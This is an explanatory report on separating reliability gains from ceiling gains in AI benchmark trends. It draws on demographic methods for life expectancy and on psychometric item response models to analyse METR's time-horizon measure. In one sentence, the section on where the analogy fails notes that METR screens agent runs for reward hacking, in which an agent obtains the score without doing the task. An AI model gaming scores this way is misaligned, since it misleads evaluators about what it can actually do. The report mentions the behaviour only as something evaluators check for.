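# Telling reliability gains from ceiling gains in AI capability trends

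## Two ways an average can rise, in lifespans and in benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by averaging results to get the share of tasks a system gets right. That average can rise because the system fails less often on tasks it could already do some of the time, which is a reliability gain, or because it succeeds on tasks it previously couldn't do, which is a ceiling gain. A rise from 60% to 70% could come from either or both. Someone deciding whether to hand routine work to the system cares mostly about reliability, while someone asking whether it will soon manage a task that no present system can do cares more about the ceiling.

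Demographers have argued over the same ambiguity for more than forty years. Life expectancy is an average, and it can rise because fewer people die early or because old people live longer. The difference matters for forecasts, because gains that come only from preventing early deaths must end once there are none left to prevent. Demographers have methods for separating the two contributions, and they have found where those methods fail, which is useful to know before applying them to AI.

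### The survival curve

The survival function S(x) is the probability that a newborn will still be alive at age x. The demographer Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits* (1997), presents it alongside the density f(x), which describes how deaths are distributed across ages, and the hazard h(x) = f(x)/S(x), which is the death rate at age x among people who survive to that age. S starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as age increases. The area under its curve equals life expectancy, since each year of age adds the fraction of people who live through it.

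If a country prevents deaths in childhood and middle age but does nothing for 90-year-olds, the left and middle of the curve rise while the right-hand end does not move. The curve then looks more like a rectangle, flat along the top and then dropping steeply. Demographers call this rectangularization, or compression of mortality, because the ages at death crowd together. If death rates fall among the very old, the right-hand end moves outward, which is usually called longevity extension or delay.

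### From Fries to Wilmoth and Horiuchi

The Stanford physician James Fries made rectangularization famous with a 1980 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He argued that the length of human life is fixed and that life expectancy had risen because fewer people died young. *What is health?* summarises how he pictured the survival curve. In 1900 it looked like a triangle, with steady losses at every age. By 1980 much of that loss had disappeared, and the ideal curve would be a sharp rectangle ending at about 85.

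Fries reached the figure of 85 by extrapolating two trends. Life expectancy at birth had been rising much faster than the expected age at death of people who had reached 65. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* (Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty, 2011) reports that American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, while life expectancy at 65 rose only about six years over the twentieth century. Life expectancy at birth cannot exceed the expected age at death of 65-year-olds, because that requires fewer than zero deaths before 65. So Fries extended both trends until they met and took the age at that point as the highest average lifespan a population could attain.

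Wilmoth found little support for such a limit. In Swedish records the highest age at death had risen steadily for at least 130 years, partly because there were more old people, and the trend showed no sign of slowing. Death rates kept rising after age 75 or 80, but more slowly than at younger ages, whereas near a fixed limit they would rise sharply. He also objected to extrapolating two converging trends in straight lines until they meet and stop, since they could as easily bend and keep rising together. He accepted that there had been substantial compression over the long run, though it slowed after 1950 in the United States, Sweden and Japan, with scattered reversals. But compression alone doesn't show that a limit exists, because ages at death can become more tightly grouped while the whole group moves to higher ages.

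Fries and colleagues later raised their estimate of the limit for the United States from 85 to 90 years and granted that a population would only ever approach it. They put the meeting point in 2035 at an age of 85.4 using trends from 1900 to 2007, and in 2083 at 89.8 using trends from 1980 to 2007. Because the estimate moves by more than four years depending on the base period, it is weak evidence that the limit is fixed.

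Part of the trouble was measurement. In 1999, Wilmoth and Horiuchi reviewed ten measures, some of the rectangularity of the survival curve and some of the spread of ages at death. Rousson and Paccaud (2010) report in *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* that the ten were so highly correlated that Wilmoth and Horiuchi thought one could choose among them for convenience. Wilmoth and Horiuchi favoured the interquartile range, the span of ages that holds the middle half of all deaths.

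Any single measure of spread mixes two opposite effects. Zhang and Li (2020), in *The ratio of expansion to compression*, explain that most populations have a threshold age, usually a couple of years below life expectancy. Averting a death before that age narrows the spread, and averting one after it widens the spread. In their examples, the spread of ages at death grew between 1990 and 1995 both among Russian men, whose life expectancy fell from 63.8 to 58.1 years during a period of social distress, and among Japanese women, whose life expectancy rose from 81.9 to 82.8. The two effects can also cancel, so a standstill in the spread, like the one after 1950, can hide progress at both ends of the age range.

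### Rousson and Paccaud's decomposition

Rousson and Paccaud used two numbers where earlier researchers had often used one, and chose them so that the mean can be calculated from the pair. Their method starts at a chosen age t0, typically 50, and sets survival at that age to 1, which removes the effect of earlier deaths. It then finds the age tQ, which they call the longevity index, by which a fraction Q of the people alive at t0 have died. With t0 = 50 and Q = 0.9, only one in ten 50-year-olds outlives tQ.

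Next they draw a rectangle around the curve, from t0 to tQ in width and from 1 − Q to 1 in height. The rectangularity index R is the share of this rectangle that lies under the survival curve. If everybody in the group lived to tQ, R would be 1.

The link to the mean takes one step. The area under the curve inside the rectangle is R × Q × (tQ − t0). Dividing it by Q, the fraction of people who die in that window, gives the average number of years they live after t0. Hence:

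mean age at death = t0 + R(tQ − t0)

This is the mean for people who are alive at t0 and die before tQ, so it leaves out the longest-lived tenth. When two curves A and B differ, the gap between their means divides exactly into two terms:

(R_B − R_A) × (average tQ − t0) + (tQ_B − tQ_A) × average R

The first term is the gain from rectangularization and the second the gain from longevity.

In Rousson and Paccaud's worked example, t0 is 50, R rises from 0.56 to 0.67, and tQ rises from 83 to 95. The mean rises from 50 + 0.56 × 33 = 68.5 years to 50 + 0.67 × 45 = 80.2 years, a gain of 11.7 years. The average tQ is 89, so rectangularization contributes 0.11 × 39 = 4.3 years, or 37% of the gain. The average R is 0.615, so longevity contributes 12 × 0.615 = 7.4 years, or 63%.

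The mean would have reached 72.1 if only R had changed, and 75.2 if only tQ had changed. Together, those separate gains fall more than a year short of the full 11.7. The remaining 0.11 × 12 = 1.3 years arises only because R and tQ both changed, and the formula splits it equally between them by using averages. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but the data don't require it.

The split also matters for forecasts because R in the formula cannot exceed 1, so if tQ stays fixed, the mean cannot pass it. Swiss women in 2006 had a mean of 83.7 years and a tQ of 96. Perfect rectangularization would have added about 12 years, and any gain beyond that would have had to come from longevity.

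### What the split depends on

Rousson and Paccaud applied the method to Swiss life tables for 1876 to 2006. For men, R rose from 0.51 to 0.68 and tQ from 80 to 93 years; for women, R rose from 0.53 to 0.73 and tQ from 81 to 96. The mean rose by 14.1 years for men and 17.0 for women, and rectangularization accounted for 45% and 44% of those gains, respectively.

Those percentages count from age 50. Counting from 40 gives 48% and 46%, and counting from 10 gives 56% and 55%. An earlier start includes the deaths of adolescents and young adults, and preventing those deaths fills out the top of the curve but hardly moves its far end. So which part of the gain is larger depends on the starting age, even though the Swiss mortality data are the same. *Global trends in lifespan inequality* (Permanyer and Scholl, 2019) reports a stronger version of this effect in data for 195 countries from 1950 to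 2015. The spread of lifespans shrank over all ages but grew almost everywhere among people over 65.

The endpoint matters at least as much. *Disentangling rectangularization and life span extension with the moving rectangle method* (Schalkwijk, Koopman and colleagues, 2016) kept the start at age 50 and moved the endpoint from the age that 10% of people outlive to the ages that 1% and 0.1% outlive. The data run from 1922 to 2009, except for Japan, where they start in 1947. The table gives the share of the gain among women that the paper's calculation attributes to rectangularization.

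| Country | Endpoint at 10% survival | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 41.6% | 53.8% | 61.1% |
| Japan | 41.6% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| Netherlands | 41.5% | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Sweden | 43.4% | 55.9% | 63.1% |
| United Kingdom | 42.5% | 56.5% | 63.7% |

For men, the shares cross 50% in the same direction. Schalkwijk and colleagues give two reasons. First, the most extreme ages had moved less than the 10% point, so there was less longevity gain. Second, a survival curve has a long, thin tail, and a rectangle that includes the tail contains more empty space. This lowers R and changes how the formula divides the same number of years.

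The best-known use of the method is Rossi, Rousson and Paccaud's *The contribution of rectangularization to the secular increase of life expectancy*, which studied nine European countries from 1922 to 2006 and found that longevity had contributed more years than rectangularization in every country except Norway. Swiss women gained 13.8 years, of which 8.2 came from longevity. The finding held when the endpoint was moved from 10% survival to 5%, but Schalkwijk and colleagues' results suggest that it would not have held at 0.1%. The findings about timing are more robust. Rectangularization sped up among men in all nine countries in the 1980s and slowed among women in six of them in the 1960s, which Rossi and colleagues attribute to men's and women's different smoking histories. An analyst who keeps the same start and endpoint throughout can learn a good deal from changes in the split, even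 if its level depends partly on which points are chosen.

The formula can also count a uniform delay in death as rectangularization. R stays constant as tQ moves from 83 to 95 only if the curve stretches, so that a death at 60 moves by under four years and a death at 80 by nearly eleven. Suppose instead that the curve slides, and everyone over 50 dies 12 years later than before. The mean then rises from 68.5 to 80.5, tQ from 83 to 95 and R from 0.56 to 0.68. These numbers are very close to those in the worked example. The formula would attribute more than a third of this gain to rectangularization, although the spread of ages at death has not changed. The Swiss figures look somewhat similar, with tQ rising by 13 years among men and the mean by 14.1.

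Other methods count a slide as delay. De Beer and Janssen (2016), in *A new parametric model to assess delay and compression of mortality*, fitted a model with separate terms for a shift of the whole age pattern and for changes in its shape at different stages of life. They studied Japan, France, the United States and Denmark between 1950 and 2010. Delay explained about two thirds of the rise in life expectancy at birth, and compression from falling mortality at young ages explained about one third. They found no strong compression in late adulthood. These results do not directly contradict the Swiss study, which covered different countries and years, but much of the difference between the two comes from their definitions. Rossi and colleagues concede that the two processes are "intrinsically linked" and hard to separate completely.

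### The success curve

The counterpart of the survival curve in AI evaluation is the success curve, which plots a system's probability of success against task difficulty. It starts high on easy tasks and falls as they get harder. The curve is based on the per-task success probability, which is the share of repeated runs on one task that the system would get right. Two runs of the same system on the same task can end differently because language models usually generate text with some randomness, and small early differences grow.

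Reliability is how dependably the system succeeds on tasks within its reach. (Psychometricians use the word differently, for the consistency of test scores.) The ceiling is the difficulty at which success falls to a stated low rate, such as 10%. The hardest task the system has ever solved is a worse measure, because it depends partly on the number of attempts. A laboratory that runs a model ten thousand times on a hard problem is more likely to see a success than one that runs the same model five times. Demographers have met the same problem with the highest recorded age at death. In their reply to critics, *Authors’ response to ‘Limitless longevity’*, Rossi, Rousson and Paccaud (2013) agree that this age depends partly on how many people reach old age, since a larger group is more likely to contain one extreme survivor. They used the 90% point for that reason.

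In this picture, a reliability gain raises the success curve on easy and medium-difficulty tasks, while a ceiling gain extends it to harder tasks. The problem demographers have with sliding curves also applies here. If the whole curve shifts towards harder tasks, the system fails less often on tasks it could already do and also succeeds at harder ones, so a method for splitting the gain needs a rule for how much to attribute to each.

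The dependence on endpoints is stronger for benchmarks. Every year of age counts equally towards life expectancy, but a benchmark average weights each level of difficulty by the number of tasks its designers happened to include. Suppose a new system raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on easy tasks and from 0% to 20% on hard ones. On a benchmark of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, the average rises by four points from reliability and four from the higher ceiling. With 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, it rises by one point from reliability and sixteen from the higher ceiling.

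### Repeated runs

Since a system can attempt a task many times, evaluators have measures with no counterpart in a life table. The plainest is pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds. For one task it equals the per-task success probability p, and for a benchmark it is the average of p over the tasks. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k. The probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If the runs are independent, then for a single task:

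pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k and pass^k diverge quickly as k grows. A system with p = 0.9 on some task has a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, and one with p = 0.1 has a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. A user who can easily check answers and discard the bad ones does well with a high pass@k, but someone who wants the same job done correctly every day needs a high pass^k.

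For a benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate these quantities for each task and then average them, because putting the benchmark's average score into the formulas gives wrong answers whenever tasks differ in success rate. For example, a system that succeeds half the time on every task and a system that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%, but only the first system's failures vary from run to run. With six runs per task, the first system therefore has a pass@6 of 98% and a pass^6 of under 2%, while the second scores 50% on both.

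Real systems fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate on these tasks was near 50%, which doesn't show how results varied from task to task.

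### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, created the time horizon, the best-known attempt to put a success curve on a scale that outsiders can understand. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's X% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes about X% of the time. The 50% horizon is the usual headline figure, and METR also reports an 80% horizon.

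METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to predict success from the logarithm of human time. The original paper used 170 tasks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed a later set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

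One can write the fitted curve for tasks of human length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The other horizons follow. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), and the length at which success drops to 10%, a natural choice for the ceiling, is h multiplied by 9^(1/b). Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes and its 10% point is 18 hours. If the slope doubles while the 50% horizon stays where it is, the 80% horizon grows to an hour and the 10% point shrinks to six. The headline number would show no change at all in a system that had become more dependable on short tasks and less capable on long ones.

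The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The measure also covers a narrow range of work, mostly well-specified software tasks that a program can score.

Both ends of the curve are harder to measure than the middle. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks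 that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help measure the ceiling, but they do little to show how often a system fails on trivial tasks, which sets the upper limit of the success curve. The logistic formula above cannot show these failures either, because it approaches 100% on easy tasks regardless of how the system performs on them.

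### Where the analogy fails

If half of a group of 50-year-olds are dead by 80, demographers can't rerun their lives to see whether the same people would die early again. AI evaluators can rerun a model on the same tasks, which lets them distinguish tasks it always fails from tasks it sometimes fails. This matters in practice because a model that fails can often try again, and if successes are easy to check, a modest chance of success on each task may be good enough. Evaluators have this advantage over demographers only if they pay for the repeated runs and publish the results for each task.

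The horizontal axis is harder to measure for benchmarks than for lifespans. Age comes from birth and death records, whereas the difficulty of a task is an estimate, often from a handful of human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to METR's results. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one human and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variation. So errors in the human times affect the position of a success curve more than the pace at which curves have moved. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, in which case the doubling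 time might be off too.

Even perfectly measured human times might be the wrong scale for difficulty. Fithian estimated from data how human time converts into difficulty for AI systems and found that the relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, with time on a logarithmic scale. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A survival curve has a definite shape because a year is the same length at any age, but the shape of a success curve depends on how the analyst scales difficulty, and the division between reliability and ceiling may depend on it too.

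The tasks on a benchmark are also separate trials, while the ages on a survival curve are successive moments in the same lives. Nobody reaches 80 without having been 79, so a survival curve can never rise. A model can fail a five-minute task and then complete a five-hour one, so its true success rate need not fall smoothly with task length, although the logistic curve assumes that it does. METR makes a related distinction when it defines long tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. A single long run is more like a lifetime, because an early mistake can ruin everything after it, and hazard models describe that case.

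Last, success on a task has to be judged in a way that death does not. METR has to search its runs for reward hacking, in which an agent obtains the score without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore the flagged runs. Open-ended work requires more judgement. In the November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs; Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. If people or programs graded the work more or less strictly, the success curve would move even if the AI system stayed the same.

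## Splitting a benchmark gain into its parts

An analyst who wants to divide a rise in average score between reliability and ceiling needs a formula for the success curve in which different numbers control different parts of the curve. Psychometricians, who study how well exams and questionnaires measure people, use such formulas, called item response models ("item" is their word for a question). They built them because a student's raw exam score depends partly on which questions are on the exam. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, gives the example of 200 students who sit a maths exam with 50 questions. An item response model has an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question, and the analyst estimates them all together from the table of right and wrong answers.

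### From one parameter to four

The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, uses only the gap between a student's ability θ and a question's difficulty δ:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when the student's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. Each one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. So the Rasch model cannot describe a student who has become more dependable without also getting better at hard questions.

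The two-parameter model multiplies the gap by a slope a:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − δ)

On a question with a slope of 2, a student one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a student one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Exam designers call the slope "discrimination" because a steep slope separates stronger students from weaker ones. In *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, van der Linden traces this model to work by Frederic Lord in 1952, though Lord used a slightly different S-shaped curve.

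Multiple-choice exams need another number. Someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so in 1968 Allan Birnbaum added a floor c for guessing. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added an upper limit d below 100%, which allows for able students who slip on easy questions. The full formula is

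p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

With c = 0.25 and d = 0.98, the success rate rises from 25% for the weakest students to 98% for the strongest. A student whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 61.5% of the time.

Barton and Lord tried the upper limit on four data sets. It improved the fit in only two of them and generally did not change the estimates of students' abilities, so exam designers had little reason to adopt it.

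For AI systems the upper limit matters more. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AI systems occasionally fail them. The usual fitting method heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much to the penalty as ten failures on tasks with even odds, and flattening the whole curve reduces that penalty. In March 2026, METR measured the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring system at the time, by refitting the curve as if every run on a task under 15 minutes had succeeded. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

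METR also tried multiplying the whole success curve by 0.995, a figure suggested by research in which people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. METR's results imply that this lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 11 and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77. METR calls this number the "reliability ceiling", meaning the upper limit of the curve, not the hardest tasks within reach. Because METR chose the figure and applied the same one to every system, the variant cannot show whether newer systems slip less often than older ones.

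### Slopes for questions and slopes for test-takers

METR models the chance that an AI system succeeds on a task of human length t as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(ln h − ln t)

This is the same logistic success curve, where h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. It has the form of the two-parameter model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. But METR bases each task's difficulty on human completion times, instead of estimating it from the answers as an exam designer would. The slope also varies by AI system in METR's model, rather than by question as in the standard model.

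METR fits each system separately, so testing a new one never changes the horizon of an old one. But it has to treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard and equally useful for telling systems apart. METR lists letting the slope vary by task as a reasonable change it has not yet tried.

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The 50% and 80% horizons and the 10% point are all special cases of this formula. The curve has only two parameters, so any two horizons determine all the others, which is why METR (2026) warns that its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one. A published 80% horizon is weaker evidence about reliability than it looks, because it depends on results at every task length, not just on the system's success rate on tasks close to that length.

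The formula also shows how much occasional mistakes on short, trivial tasks can distort an estimate of the ceiling. Opus 4.6's horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes imply a slope of about 0.6 and a 10% point of nearly 500 hours. After METR's change to the short tasks, the slope is about 0.9 and the 10% point is under 100 hours, so those mistakes are enough to make the first estimate five times as large as the second. Both estimates are extrapolations, because METR's suite at the time had no task longer than 30 hours.

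The idea of giving the test-taker a slope dates back to at least 1977, when the psychologist James Lumsden called it "person reliability". *The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979) repeats his example of a bright but careless student who gets the same overall score as a steady, average one. The two need different teaching, but a single ability score doesn't distinguish them. Lumsden proposed plotting one person's success rate against question difficulty, which is what a success curve does for an AI system. Bell's *Person Fit and Person Reliability* points out that the result has the same mathematical form as the ordinary two-parameter model, with the slope assigned to the person instead of the question.

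Lumsden attributed the slope to fluctuations in a person's ability, which he divided into long-term trends, swells that come with mood, and tremors from one moment to the next. A person answers correctly if their ability at that moment exceeds the question's difficulty, δ. If the tremors follow a bell curve around the person's average ability, θ, with standard deviation s, the success rate is the area of a standard bell curve below (θ − δ)/s, and the slope is 1/s. Someone with no tremors would correctly answer every question below their ability and none above it. On this reading, a slope of 1 on METR's curve would mean that the longest task a system can manage varies from run to run by a typical factor of about six. A slope of 2 would mean a factor of about two and a half.

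Not all psychometricians welcomed the idea. Trabin and Weiss quote Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of the Rasch model, who thought that studying such variation would "wreak havoc with the logic and practice of measurement". Ferrando and Navarro-González (2021) object more specifically that Lumsden's original model implies equal slopes for all questions, which real questionnaires don't have. The model also implies that lengthening a test would not make its scores more consistent, though in practice it does. Lumsden later dropped the assumption that questions contain no error. In *Variations on a theme by Thurstone* (1980), he derived the Rasch model and several two-parameter models as special cases of one more general model.

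Measurements on people gave the idea only modest support. According to Trabin and Weiss, Charles Mosier estimated ability and variability for individual test-takers in the early 1940s. The consistency between two halves of a test was 0.88 for his ability estimates and 0.55 for his variability estimates. Trabin and Weiss gave 216 vocabulary questions to 151 college students and found that a standard three-parameter model, with no personal slope, predicted the curves of over 90% of them well. Bell found a clearer pattern in the answers of 319 Australian school students to 40 verbal questions. The shallower a student's curve, the worse the Rasch model fitted their answers, with a correlation of −0.84. So what the Rasch model treats as misfit may be a real difference in how consistent people are, although Bell allows that guessing on multiple-choice questions could produce some of it.

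Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, considered a third possibility, that the slope is a property of the kind of ability being tested. He suggested that success at telling musical pitches apart might fall sharply with difficulty for everyone, while success on vocabulary questions might fall gradually, since even people with small vocabularies know a few rare words. If this holds for AI too, a change in a system's slope could reflect a change in the benchmark's mix of subjects.

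AI evaluators can estimate a personal slope more precisely than Mosier could, because they can run one system many times on hundreds of tasks, but they still can't treat it as a direct measure of reliability. When tasks of the same human length differ in difficulty for AI, a perfectly consistent system will succeed on some and fail on others, so its curve will slope gently. GPT-5 always passed some tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed others, which fits that explanation better than it fits Lumsden's tremors. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* reports slopes mostly between 0.7 and 1.1 for older AI systems, and suggests that noisy task lengths explain why they tend to fall a little below 1. Few people would conclude that professional engineers are less reliable than GPT-2, even though the slope for human test-takers on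 the same scale is only 0.56.

The size of this effect is in dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gave each task its own difficulty and then estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. The horizon was about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the unusually hard ones pull the average down. METR had reported 15 minutes. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR described a similar model that gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If he is right, 0.8 minutes is much too low, but in both models part of the slope still comes from the tasks.

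### Shifting, steepening and rising at the easy end

Adding an upper limit d to METR's curve gives

p(t) = d / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Now h is the task length at which success falls to half of d, and the p-horizon becomes h(d/p − 1)^(1/b). If d is 0.9, there is no 95% horizon, because success stays below 95% on even the shortest tasks. The table starts from one curve and changes one number at a time.

| Curve | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
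|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: d = 0.90, h = 60 minutes, b = 1 | 89% | 72% | 45% | 18% | 5% |
| Shift: h = 240 minutes | 90% | 85% | 72% | 45% | 18% |
| Steeper: b = 2 | 90% | 85% | 45% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Higher limit: d = 0.98 | 96% | 78% | 49% | 20% | 6% |

Raising the upper limit on success rates is the clearest case of a reliability gain. It increases every success rate by the same proportion, about 9%, so it adds the most percentage points on easy tasks, where success was already high. The ceiling rises only slightly, from 8 hours to 8.8 hours.

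A shift multiplies every horizon by four, raising the ceiling from 8 hours to 32. It also makes the system more reliable on 15-minute tasks, so calling it a ceiling gain is a convention. The argument for this convention is that the curve keeps its shape. The system has the same pattern of successes and failures as before, but on tasks four times as long. Similarly, if everyone in a population died 12 years later, the spread of ages at death would stay the same.

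Steepening is ambiguous because it raises success on tasks shorter than h and lowers it on longer ones. In the table, the steeper curve has a ceiling of only 2.8 hours. The change helps someone who needs 15-minute tasks done but hurts someone who hopes for an occasional success on a four-hour task. Steepening can also look like a shift. In the table, both raise success on 15-minute tasks from 72% to 85% and both give 90% at one minute, so they would be hard to distinguish on a benchmark with no tasks longer than 15 minutes.

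The effect of a steeper slope also depends on which point of the curve stays fixed. In METR's formula, that point is the 50% horizon, h. If the ceiling instead stays at 8 hours while the slope doubles from 1 to 2, h has to rise from 60 minutes to 170, and success on one-hour tasks goes from 45% to 80%. As in Fries's rectangle, the gains are large on everything within reach and absent at the far end. Most people would call this a pure reliability gain, but in METR's terms it combines a steeper slope with a much longer 50% horizon.

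### A worked decomposition

The method below is this report's own illustration, not an established technique. It summarises a success curve by the area under it, as demographers do with survival curves, and splits a change in that area into two terms. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a personal project, also summarises METR's data with an integral of the whole curve, alongside the 50% and 80% horizons.

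Plot success against the natural logarithm of task length, starting from a shortest length t0. The area under the curve is then

(d/b) × ln(1 + (h/t0)^b)

If h is many times t0, the 1 inside the logarithm makes almost no difference. Dropping it leaves (d/b) × b × ln(h/t0), in which the slope cancels:

area ≈ d × ln(h/t0)

The right-hand side is the area of a rectangle of height d from t0 to h. The curve falls short of the rectangle before h and extends beyond it after h, and these differences nearly cancel because the S-shape is symmetrical. One unit of area corresponds to 100% success over a 2.7-fold range of task lengths.

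When a new system replaces an old one, the change in area divides exactly into

(change in d) × (average of ln(h/t0)) + (change in ln h) × (average d)

where the averages are over the old and new systems. The first term is the reliability gain and the second the ceiling gain. As in Rousson and Paccaud's method, using averages shares the joint effect of the two changes equally between them.

If t0 is 1 minute, d rises from 0.90 to 0.98 and h rises from 60 to 240 minutes, the old area is 0.90 × 4.09 = 3.69 and the new area is 0.98 × 5.48 = 5.37. The gain, calculated from the unrounded areas, is 1.69. The reliability term is 0.08 × 4.79 = 0.38, or 23% of the gain. The ceiling term is 1.39 × 0.94 = 1.30, or 77%. The approximation is close here, since the exact areas with a slope of 1 are 3.70 and 5.38.

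Steepening the curve around h leaves the area almost unchanged. On the old curve, doubling the slope from 1 to 2 moves the exact area from 3.70 to 3.69. A rise from 0.7 to 1.1, about the range among the older systems, moves it from 3.76 to 3.69. That same rise increases success on 15-minute tasks from 65% to 74% and cuts success on four-hour tasks from 25% to 16%. These changes nearly cancel in the area, so an analyst who uses it should also report the slope.

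The split has worse problems when the slope and h change together. In the example where the ceiling stayed at 8 hours and the slope doubled, the area grew because h went from 60 to 170 minutes. The formula would attribute the whole increase to the ceiling, even though the ceiling did not move. Following Rousson and Paccaud more closely avoids this. The rectangle then ends at the 10% point, and reliability is measured by the average success rate between one minute and that point. In the worked case with d = 0.98 and h = 240, the 10% point goes from 8 to 35 hours, and the average success rate below it rises from 58% to 69%. Reliability now accounts for 44% of the gain, compared with 23% under the first method.

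But if h goes from 60 to 240 minutes and nothing else changes, this second method wrongly attributes about a third of the gain to reliability, for the same reason that Rousson and Paccaud's formula counts a uniform delay in death partly as rectangularization. The first method suits systems whose curves have similar slopes. The second is closer to what people mean by a ceiling, but it depends on success rates near 10%, which few benchmarks measure well. When the two methods disagree as much as they do here, the result is best given as a range.

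The starting length also affects the result. METR's suite includes tasks that take people one second. Starting the area there, with the same d and h, raises the reliability share under the first method from 23% to 35%, because an improvement in the upper limit then counts over a wider range of easy tasks. The logarithmic scale is also a choice, and it gives every tenfold rise in h the same weight, although Nguyen and Fithian found some of those rises much easier for AI systems than others.

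### The mix of difficulties on a benchmark

The area weights every doubling of task length equally, but real benchmarks don't, and their mix of easy and hard tasks can reverse the result. The next table applies the improvement from the worked case (d from 0.90 to 0.98, h from 60 to 240 minutes, slope 1) to three imaginary benchmarks, each with equal numbers of tasks at three lengths. The success rate on any task is d multiplied by 1/(1 + t/h), so the same averaging rule splits the gain between d and h. The table gives the average over the tasks.

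| Benchmark | Old score | New score | Reliability gain | Ceiling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 1, 2 and 4 minutes | 86.7% | 97.1% | 7.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Medium: 15, 30 and 60 minutes | 59.0% | 85.9% | 6.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Hard: 4, 8 and 16 hours | 11.1% | 33.8% | 1.9 points | 20.8 points |

The AI systems are the same in every row, but three quarters of the gain on the easy benchmark comes from reliability, while more than nine tenths of the gain on the hard one comes from the higher ceiling. Someone who followed only the easy benchmark would see a score approaching 100%, while someone who followed only the hard one would see a score that had tripled.

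Fitting a curve to the results, as METR does, reduces this dependence but does not remove it. Tasks of the same length differ in subject and in difficulty for AI, so adding or removing a few can change the fit. The mix would affect only the precision of the estimates if tasks of every length followed the curve exactly. METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

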